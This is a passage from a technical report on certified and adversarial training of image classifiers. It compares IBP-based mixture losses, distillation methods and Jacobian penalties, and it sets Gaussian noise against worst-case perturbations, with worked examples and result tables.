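The other three formulas apply IBP to the whole allowed set and mix the result with the attack. Let $A$ be the attack loss and $U$ the IBP upper bound. Let $z_{\text{adv}}$ be the leads of the correct class over the other classes on the attacked image, and $\underline z$ the lower bounds that IBP gives for those leads. Then

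$$\mathcal L^{\text{CC-IBP}}_\alpha=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-[(1-\alpha)z_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\underline z]_j}\Big),$$

$$\mathcal L^{\text{MTL-IBP}}_\alpha=(1-\alpha)A+\alpha U,\qquad \mathcal L^{\text{Exp-IBP}}_\alpha=A^{1-\alpha}U^{\alpha}.$$

CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the leads before computing the loss, and CC stands for "convex combination". MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses. MTL stands for "multi-task learning", because such a sum is a common way to train one network for two tasks. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses, which puts α in the exponents. For the same α, neither the CC-IBP loss nor the Exp-IBP loss can exceed the MTL-IBP loss.

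The first cat picture in this report had an attack loss of 0.64 under PGD and an upper bound of 2.41 on the loss. At α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 2.41 = 0.82. The table shows the three mixtures at three values of α.

| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.24 |

### Certifying a network trained on an invalid bound

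The worst-case loss on the cat picture is 0.90, so MTL-IBP gives a valid upper bound for that image only if α is at least about 0.15. This threshold depends on the image and the weights. If IBP is exact on an image and the attack misses the worst input, every α below 1 gives a loss below the worst case. SABR's loss can also fall below the worst case, because the worst input may lie outside its small box.

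A certificate can be valid even if the training bound was not, because the verifier checks the finished network over the whole allowed set and its proof does not depend on the training loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues first tried to certify each image with IBP and CROWN, which are fast. If both failed, they ran branch and bound, the usual form of complete verification, for up to 30 minutes per image. The table gives the certified accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks in per cent.

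| ε | Training loss | IBP | Better of IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| 2/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.00 | 47.87 | 61.65 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| 8/255 | Exp-IBP | 33.88 | 33.88 | 35.04 |

At ε = 2/255, IBP certifies no images, even though its bound was part of the training loss. The small IBP term still made the networks simple enough for branch and bound to certify more than 60% of images. Pure IBP training penalises the network more than is necessary with such a strong verifier. CC-IBP had 80.09% clean accuracy, while the best earlier IBP result that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues list for this setting had 68.06% clean and 56.18% certified accuracy, on a network twice as wide.

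The attack is also essential at this radius. When the experimenters replaced the attacked image in CC-IBP with the clean one and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy was 38.80%. A one-step attack raised it to 62.94%. Using eight steps added less than a percentage point and made training 64% longer. At 8/255, the one-step attack did slightly better than the eight-step one.

The choice of formula made much less difference than the tuning. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, earlier work had reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy for SABR. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.01, strengthened a penalty on the size of the weights, and obtained 38.68% and 25.85% with the same method. CC-IBP reached 38.61% and 26.39%. The team tuned its networks on the evaluation images, as is common in the field, so its figures are somewhat optimistic.

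### Closeness to the worst-case loss

Earlier work assumed that a training loss closer to the worst-case loss would give a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They trained on 80% of the training images and validated on the rest. For each loss they tried five values of α, from 0.001 to 0.03 at ε = 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255.

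They could not compute the exact worst-case loss, so they estimated it on 100 validation images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on the correct class's lead over each other class. They measured how close the training loss was to this estimate by the average difference and the root-mean-square difference. They defined the best model as the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and estimated worst-case loss.

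The best model did not necessarily have the training loss closest to the branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss. The best models had a training loss above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Only the result at 2/255 is conclusive, because branch and bound gives an upper bound when it stops early. A training loss above the estimate is therefore at least as far above the true worst-case loss, whereas one below the estimate may be very close to the true loss.

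The experimenters then retrained the networks on all the training images, choosing α by each criterion in turn. The table gives clean and certified test accuracy in per cent.

| ε | Loss | α of the best validation model | Clean / certified | α of the closest loss | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 | 0.003 | 81.93 / 61.12 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 | 0.003 | 79.86 / 62.43 |
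| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 | 0.003 | 81.48 / 60.01 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 | 0.7 | 51.45 / 35.29 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23 / 33.47 | 0.7 | 51.95 / 35.01 |

In five of the six rows, choosing the closest loss gave a lower sum of clean and certified accuracy, by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and in the sixth both criteria selected the same α. Each row compares single training runs, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the first criterion, because that criterion selects α using a similar sum. At 2/255, the closest losses produced networks with higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy, a trade-off some designers might prefer. The experiment therefore shows that closeness is an unreliable way to choose α, but it does not show that choosing α this way is harmful.

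For the SABR networks at 2/255, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues ran the attack with a radius of 4.2/255, so SABR's small box could lie well outside the allowed set. SABR still performed about as well as the other losses, which counts against Müller and colleagues' suggestion that it works because the box is likely to contain the worst input.

The earlier analysis of slack explains why closeness need not help. MTL-IBP can be written as

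$$\mathcal L^{\text{MTL-IBP}}_\alpha=\text{worst-case loss}+\alpha\cdot\text{slack}-(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{shortfall},$$

where the shortfall is the amount by which the attack underestimates the worst-case loss. The last two terms together act as a hidden penalty, which can now be negative. As with slack alone, only the way they change with the weights affects training.

### Preventing catastrophic overfitting

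Because the shortfall enters the loss with a minus sign, training can lower the loss by making the attack less effective, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. The IBP term counteracts this. The attack loss cannot be negative, so MTL-IBP is always at least α times the upper bound, and a large enough α keeps the loss high on a network that has collapsed in this way.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested whether this works, tuning the losses for robustness to attacks instead of certified accuracy. They first trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in work on fast adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Training with plain FGSM collapsed about halfway through at ε = 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii.

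A harder test used N-FGSM, which collapses only at larger radii. The experimenters tuned α for accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255 and used the same value at every radius. On CIFAR-10, both losses prevented the collapse. They gave much higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM at 20/255 and 24/255, and at 24/255 they also beat training on five-step PGD while taking less time. At 12/255, where N-FGSM does not collapse, they lowered robust accuracy considerably. Tuning α separately for each radius would avoid much of this drop, since α = 0 gives N-FGSM.

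The results on other datasets were worse. On CIFAR-100, both losses prevented the collapse at radii of 20/255 and above but reduced average robustness at every radius below 24/255. Training with ELLE, which penalises non-linearity in the loss surface, gave significantly more robust models on that dataset at all radii. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

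### Why deeper networks are difficult

MTL-IBP probably failed on SVHN because the network was deep. IBP's intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, and the IBP loss of an untrained PreActResNet-18 was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks in the study. De Palma, Durand and colleagues therefore had to set MTL-IBP's coefficient to 10⁻⁸ on CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on SVHN. With coefficients this small, the IBP term either dominates the loss while the bounds are wide or almost disappears once they have narrowed.

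Exp-IBP handles large upper bounds better because it averages the logarithms of the attack loss and the upper bound, with weight α on the bound. If the upper bound grows by a factor of 10¹⁰, MTL-IBP's second term grows by the same factor. With α = 0.02, the value used in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the Exp-IBP loss grows only by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. When the losses were tuned for certification on PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, IBP certified almost 20% of validation images for the network trained with Exp-IBP and almost none for those trained with MTL-IBP, CC-IBP or SABR. The choice of formula therefore matters on deeper networks, even though it makes little difference on the seven-layer network that most certified training uses.

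Certified training methods also rely on specially scaled initial weights, a limit on the size of each gradient step and a gradual increase in the radius. The usual short schedule for PreActResNet-18 omits most of these measures, and pure IBP training was too unstable to use with it.

### When pure IBP beats ten-step PGD

De Palma, Durand and colleagues could use pure IBP, which involves no attack, on the seven-layer network with 160 epochs of training. The table gives the mean accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, with the 95% confidence interval over five runs.

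| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 ± 0.30 | 7.13 ± 11.43 | 0.23 ± 0.64 | 0.02 ± 0.06 |
| Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 38.44 ± 0.25 | 20.72 ± 1.54 | 14.79 ± 1.61 | 3.25 ± 0.44 |
| Pure IBP | 29.43 ± 0.96 | 21.72 ± 0.68 | 16.73 ± 0.43 | 3.78 ± 0.16 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 ± 0.71 | 18.19 ± 0.32 | 11.47 ± 0.29 | 5.52 ± 0.18 |
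| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 ± 0.65 | 21.13 ± 0.60 | 15.14 ± 0.46 | 6.15 ± 0.16 |

On CIFAR-10, training with pure IBP gave higher average accuracy under attack than training with ten-step PGD at 16/255 and 24/255, but only the lead at 24/255 is clear, because the intervals overlap at 16/255. At 24/255, IBP bounds also certified 16.56% of images on the IBP-trained network, nearly all of those it classified correctly under AutoAttack, and none on the PGD-trained network. Certified training therefore does not always sacrifice robustness to attacks, contrary to the common view.

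But the advantage holds only in a narrow range of settings. At 24/255, both methods scored only a few points above the 10% that a classifier would get under any attack by giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label. At the standard radius of 8/255, ten-step PGD was almost 11 points ahead of IBP, and it was also clearly ahead on CIFAR-100. De Palma, Durand and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the larger number of classes.

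### ForwAbs

Computing the IBP bound takes about as long as two passes through the network, which is a considerable addition to a one-step attack. De Palma, Durand and colleagues therefore designed a penalty called ForwAbs that takes one pass. It starts from the width of the input intervals, 2ε, and multiplies by the absolute values of each layer's weights:

$$\bar\delta^{1}=2\epsilon\,|W^1|\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta^{k}=|W^k|\,\bar\delta^{k-1},\qquad \mathcal L^{\text{ForwAbs}}_\lambda=A+\lambda\sum_i\bar\delta^{n}_i.$$

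Here **1** is a vector of ones, $n$ is the number of layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation leaves out the ReLUs, which can narrow an interval but never widen it, so the result is an upper limit on the width of IBP's output intervals. For the earlier network that adds the ReLUs of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, IBP's output interval has a width of 4, and ForwAbs gives 8.

Apart from statistics used to normalise the layers, the ForwAbs term depends only on the weights and ε. It penalises the weights and does not bound the loss on any image. A strong L1 penalty on the weights did not reduce the IBP loss nearly as much, probably because it does not account for how each layer multiplies the interval widths from the layer before.

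ForwAbs prevented catastrophic overfitting in the same CIFAR-10 tests as Exp-IBP and slightly improved robustness on SVHN. On the seven-layer network with the long schedule, it reached 14.39% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255, above five-step PGD but below ten-step PGD. Its widths grow even faster with depth than IBP's. The best λ was around 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² for the shallower networks.

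### Learning from an empirically robust teacher

Networks trained on attacks have better clean and robust accuracy than certifiable ones, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to certifiable networks through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and trains on PGD attacks.

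*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which adds a distillation penalty to the CC-IBP loss. The penalty compares the teacher's and student's features, which are the activations just before the last layer. Ideally, it would measure the largest squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features on any allowed image. That distance is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so CC-Dist again places its estimate between an attack and an IBP bound, using the same α.

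Suppose one of the teacher's features is 1.0, the student's value under attack is 1.2 and IBP limits the student's value to between 0 and 3. At α = 0.1, CC-Dist uses an interval whose ends lie a tenth of the way from 1.2 to the IBP limits, at 1.08 and 1.38. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end, 0.38² ≈ 0.14. It would be 0.04 at α = 0 and 4 at α = 1.

The table compares CC-Dist with plain CC-IBP, averaged over six runs, in per cent.

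| Dataset and ε | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

All the gains exceed the 95% confidence intervals, except for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Similar penalties also raised the clean accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP at the smaller radii, but clearly raised certified accuracy only for MTL-IBP. The student gets little of its certifiability from the teacher. On the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

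*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes a simpler method, AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a comparison between teacher and student:

$$\mathcal L^{\text{AD-CERT}}_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha U.$$

Up to a constant, the first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. These probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns probability 0.8 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the student's logit for "cat" should exceed its logit for "dog" by log 8, or about 2.1. The ordinary attack loss has no finite target, because it keeps falling as this gap grows.

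AD-CERT is not an expressive loss, because its first term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In a two-class problem, suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.99 under attack. The KL term is then 1.18, although the attack loss is 0.01. AD-CERT still certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, compared with 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues. On Tiny ImageNet it certified 28.19%, compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP.

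The paper also reports a gain of up to 5.40 points over CC-Dist, but this gain is measured against a rerun of CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and teacher. The rerun certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 64.60% for CC-Dist with its own settings. Compared with CC-Dist's original results, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher and its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. A second AD-CERT result at 8/255 was 35.60%, less than 0.1 points above CC-Dist.

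Neither method matches SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet, whose special architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, certified 40.39% of images with 54.84% clean accuracy. But it does much worse than either method at the smaller radii.

### Choosing the coefficient

The radius has the largest effect on α. These are the values that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues chose for certification with branch and bound:

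| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At small radii, branch and bound can certify networks trained with little regularisation, so a small α is enough. At larger radii, branch and bound adds little to simpler verifiers, so training has to make the network easier to certify. An α chosen for one formula does not carry over to another. At 2/255, Exp-IBP needs a larger α than MTL-IBP because its loss is lower for the same α. The best α values for Exp-IBP at this radius lie in a narrow range around 0.1.

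A designer who can run only a weak verifier also needs a larger α. IBP certified no images for the 2/255 networks in the earlier table, so those networks would be useless to someone who could run only IBP. Raising α usually increases the accuracy that IBP can certify but steadily lowers clean accuracy. Under branch and bound, certified accuracy may first rise with α and then fall. AD-CERT showed the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet, and its certified accuracy dropped steeply once α became too small.

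The best α for robustness to attacks can be very different from the best α for certified accuracy. On the seven-layer network at 8/255, De Palma, Durand and colleagues found 0.005 best for Exp-IBP, a hundredth of the value for certified accuracy in the table. At 24/255 they used 0.75. On CIFAR-100 at 20/255, where N-FGSM did not collapse on this network, no α above zero helped. It therefore makes sense to train with α = 0 first and add an IBP term only if the network collapses or has to be certifiable.

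De Palma, Bunel and colleagues first searched for the order of magnitude and then refined the value. For certified training, a practical criterion is the sum of the clean loss and the estimated worst-case loss on held-out images. With ten classes, each image has nine leads to bound, so running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each lead takes under four hours for 100 images. Certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set with a limit of 30 minutes per image could take up to 208 days on one GPU, although most images need far less time than the limit.

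## Choosing between Gaussian noise and worst-case perturbations

Many of the losses described so far compare a network's output on an image with its output on a changed copy. The designer can make that copy by adding random noise or by running an attack. Random noise requires one extra pass through the network, whereas a ten-step attack requires ten forward and ten backward passes. The two choices also penalise different properties of the network, even when the penalty formula is the same.

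### All directions or the worst direction

Take the penalty to be the squared change in the logits, $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$. For a small change δ, the network is almost linear, so

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J\delta.$$

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every input value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so $J$ has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. $J$ stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. At most ten of them are above zero, because $J$ has ten rows.

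If δ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² for each input value, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb E\|J\delta\|_2^2=\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2=\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. If δ is the worst change of ℓ2 length at most $r$, the penalty is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}\|J\delta\|_2^2=r^2s_1^2=r^2\|J\|_{\text{op}}^2,$$

where $\|J\|_{\text{op}}$ is the operator norm, also called the spectral norm. Noise therefore penalises sensitivity in all directions and an attack penalises it only in the worst one. Suppose one network has singular values 3 and 1, and another has two singular values of √5. Noise gives both networks the same penalty, 10σ². The attack gives the first 9r² and the second 5r².

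The squared Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the squared operator norm, and exceeds it by the sum of all the squared singular values except the largest. With ten classes, the bound is at most ten times the squared operator norm. Minimising the bound by gradient descent shrinks all the singular values, including those that no worst-case attack would use. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, made the same distinction for the weight matrices of single layers, where a spectral penalty has little effect on directions with smaller singular values.

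*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports measurements on handwritten digits that are consistent with this. Adversarial training lowered the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on perturbed images without penalising it directly. But the average norm on unchanged images was still 0.141, compared with 0.032 for networks trained with a Frobenius penalty.

The KL penalty in TRADES behaves similarly. For small changes it is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $\Delta=J\delta$ and $H$ is the matrix from You and Lee's bound, evaluated at the clean image. Noise then gives $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the sum of the eigenvalues of $J^\top HJ$, and an attack gives $\tfrac{r^2}{2}$ times the largest one. A network can lower either penalty by becoming more confident on the clean image, because this shrinks the entries of $H$. In a two-class problem,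 the entries are about 25 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5.

A designer can also penalise the Jacobian directly. Yoshida and Miyato considered this impractical in 2017 because differentiating the Jacobian takes too much computation. Hoffman and colleagues later found an estimate that takes little computation, which *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes. The method draws a random unit vector $v$ with one entry per class and computes the gradient of $v\cdot f(x)$ with respect to the image. On average, the squared length of that gradient is the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of classes, and a single random vector per training step is enough in practice. Many methods penalise an upper bound on the operator norm, computed from each layer's weights, whereas *Exact Spectral Norm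 Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) targets the exact value and reports better accuracy on new images than earlier spectral penalties.

### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that the link between attacks and the operator norm can be exact. They consider training on the clean loss plus a multiple of $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q$, where PGD chooses δ within an ℓp ball. This is equivalent to penalising the norm

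$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q,$$

which is the operator norm above when $p=q=2$. The theorem has three conditions:

- The ball is so small that every ReLU keeps the same state, active or inactive, throughout it.
- PGD's step size goes to infinity, so that each step forgets the previous position and keeps only the new direction.
- The attack maximises the distance between clean and perturbed logits, with $p$ and $q$ each equal to 1, 2 or ∞.

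The first condition makes the network exactly linear inside the ball, so the largest change in the logits is ε times the norm. The second turns PGD into the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value. In the ℓ2 case, each round multiplies the current direction by $J$ and then by $J^\top$, and rescales the result to length 1.

Suppose a Jacobian has singular values 3 and 1, and the starting direction is (0.1, 0.995), almost entirely along the weaker axis. After one round of power iteration, the direction is (0.67, 0.74) and the network stretches it by 2.14. After two rounds, it is (0.99, 0.12) and the stretch is 2.98, close to the maximum of 3. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why networks trained on one-step attacks do not resist many-step ones. One gradient step corresponds to a single round, which generally doesn't get close enough to the worst direction.

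The theorem does not cover the usual attack on the cross-entropy. That attack follows $J^\top(p-y)$, where $p$ is the class probabilities and $y$ the correct label, so it pushes the input towards the change that most favours wrong classes, which may not be the change that moves the logits furthest. Under the standard ℓ∞ threat model, computing $\|J\|_{\infty,2}$ is also NP-hard in general, so PGD may miss the worst direction even in a linear network.

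No realistic ball stays inside one region of constant ReLU states, so Roth and colleagues tested how well the equivalence holds in practice. They trained one seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training and another with the spectral penalty on $J$, setting the penalty's strength so that both had the same clean accuracy. The two networks were about equally accurate under ten-step PGD. In both, the singular values on 200 test images were much smaller than after ordinary training, and the attack's perturbations lined up with the directions of the largest singular values. Penalising the spectral norms of the separate weight matrices barely changed the singular values. The product of these norms is an upper bound on the operator norm for every input, including inputs that never occur, so it can be arbitrarily loose near the data.

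Unlike the ordinary network, both trained networks were also nearly linear over the whole training radius, so they approximately satisfied the first condition. Near-linearity therefore comes partly from the training that the theorem describes. The equivalence is least reliable early in training and after catastrophic overfitting, when the loss curves sharply inside the ball.

### The effect of 3,072 dimensions

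The two penalties above use different measures of size, σ for noise and $r$ for an attack. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of $n$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$, so a fair comparison sets $r=\sigma\sqrt n$. Noise and attacks then differ by much more than the factor of ten between the squared norms.

Consider a loss that is linear in the input, with gradient $g$. A step of length $r$ along $g$ raises the loss by $r\|g\|$. A step of the same length in a random direction changes it by a typical amount of

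$$\frac{r\|g\|}{\sqrt n},$$

with either sign. For $n=3072$, the square root is 55.4. If $\|g\|=1$ and $r=0.5$, the worst step raises the loss by 0.5 and a random step typically changes it by 0.009. Only about one random step in 70 million has even a tenth of the worst-case effect.

The advantage of ℓ∞ attacks over random noise varies more with the gradient $g$. FGSM raises a linear loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, while randomly adding or subtracting ε at each input value changes it by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. The ratio is 55 if all entries of the gradient have the same size, about 44 if they follow a normal distribution, and 1 if the loss depends on a single input value.

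Linear regression shows the same effect without any approximation. Let $w$ be the weights and $e$ the prediction error on an unchanged input. The two versions of the squared loss are

$$\text{noise: } e^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2,\qquad \text{attack: } \big(|e|+r\|w\|\big)^2=e^2+2r|e|\|w\|+r^2\|w\|^2.$$

Training on noise is ridge regression, with a fixed penalty on the squared weights. The attack adds a term that grows with the error. With $e=\|w\|=1$ and $r=0.5$, the attack raises the loss from 1 to 2.25, while noise of the same length raises it to 1.00008. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied gradient descent on the attack version with Gaussian data from one class. The risk evolves like that of least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training, up to constant factors that do not depend on the dimension. If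 training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. In this simple model, an attack works like a much stronger version of the noise penalty.

Making the noise 55 times larger to compensate would ruin the picture. To match an attack of length 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.5 per input value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The network would also no longer be close to linear over such distances. A designer can instead keep the noise small and multiply the penalty by 3,072. This works in a linear network and amounts to a Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian. But it measures the slope only at the image itself, whereas an attack's effect also depends on curvature further out in the allowed set.

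### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Noise can still carry information about attacks, because a classifier that makes some errors in noise must have a decision boundary somewhere. Suppose the boundary is flat, so that the errors fill a half-space at distance $d$ from the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The error rate μ in noise is therefore $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

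$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The distances for σ = 0.1 are as follows.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the second row to show why small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of such noisy copies, its nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the image, less than a twentieth of that length. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, so the nearest error would be further away than most noisy copies. The table also shows that cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error.

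Real decision boundaries are curved, but part of the relation holds for any classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ < 1/2, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Equality holds when the errors form a half-space, so no other shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error.

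The inequality concerns distances from the *noisy* copies and doesn't limit how far the clean image is from its nearest error. Suppose a network is wrong on exactly the inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of noisy copies are that far away, so the error rate matches the second row of the table, but the clean image's nearest error is 5.71 away instead of 0.23.

The relation can also fail dangerously, by overestimating the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the errors fill a layer 0.0001 thick at a distance of 0.05 from the image. Only 0.035% of noisy copies land in it, and from that rate the half-space formula predicts a distance of 0.34, almost seven times the true distance.

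Whether errors under noise predict vulnerability to attacks therefore depends on the shape of real error regions. For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance for most images was close to what a half-space error region would predict. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

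Predictions for single images can be much further off. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network classify a picture of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

### A scale between noise and the worst case

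Noise gives every perturbation its natural weight, and the worst-case loss gives all the weight to one. The exponentially weighted average lies between them:

$$L_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\pi}\,e^{\beta\,\ell(x+\delta)}.$$

Here π is the prior, the distribution of perturbations assumed in advance, and β > 0 determines how strongly high losses count. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the TRADES penalty.) Suppose the loss is 0 for 99% of the perturbations and 5 for the other 1%.

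| β | Value of $L_\beta$ | Weight on the bad 1% |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4.54 | almost 100% |
| towards infinity | 5 | 100% |

The weights in the last column come from a second way to write the same quantity:

$$L_\beta=\max_\rho\Big\{\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\rho}\,\ell(x+\delta)-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

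In this dual form, an adversary may draw perturbations from any distribution ρ but is penalised for departing from the prior π. The best choice, $\rho^*$, has density proportional to $\pi(\delta)e^{\beta\ell(x+\delta)}$. Substituting the logarithm of this density into the expression in braces gives $L_\beta-\tfrac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^*)$, which is largest when $\rho=\rho^*$. Training on plain noise fixes ρ = π. An attack that returns one fixed perturbation incurs an infinite penalty under any continuous prior, so it appears only in the limit of large β.

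Moving all the weight onto a region with prior probability μ incurs a penalty of $\log(1/\mu)/\beta$. For the bad 1% at β = 10, the penalty is 0.46, which is the difference between 5 and 4.54. At the same β, the penalty for a region with a probability of one in 70 million is 1.8, so that region still matters if the loss there is 5.

### A linear loss with Gaussian noise

For a linear loss and the prior $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$, the average has a closed form. The quantity $g^\top\delta$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, so

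$$\mathbb E\,e^{\beta g^\top\delta}=e^{\beta^2\sigma^2\|g\|^2/2}\quad\text{and}\quad L_\beta=\ell(x)+\frac{\beta\sigma^2\|g\|^2}{2}.$$

The adversary's best distribution has density proportional to $\exp(-\|\delta\|^2/2\sigma^2+\beta g^\top\delta)$. Completing the square shows that this is the original Gaussian with its centre moved along the gradient:

$$\rho^*=\mathcal N(\beta\sigma^2g,\ \sigma^2I).$$

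The shift raises the expected loss by $\beta\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, and the KL penalty offsets exactly half of that increase. With $\|g\|=1$, σ = 0.1 and β = 10, the centre moves by 0.1, the expected loss rises by 0.1 and the KL penalty is 0.05. Typical noise has a length of 5.54, so a shift of less than 2% of that length produces the whole increase.

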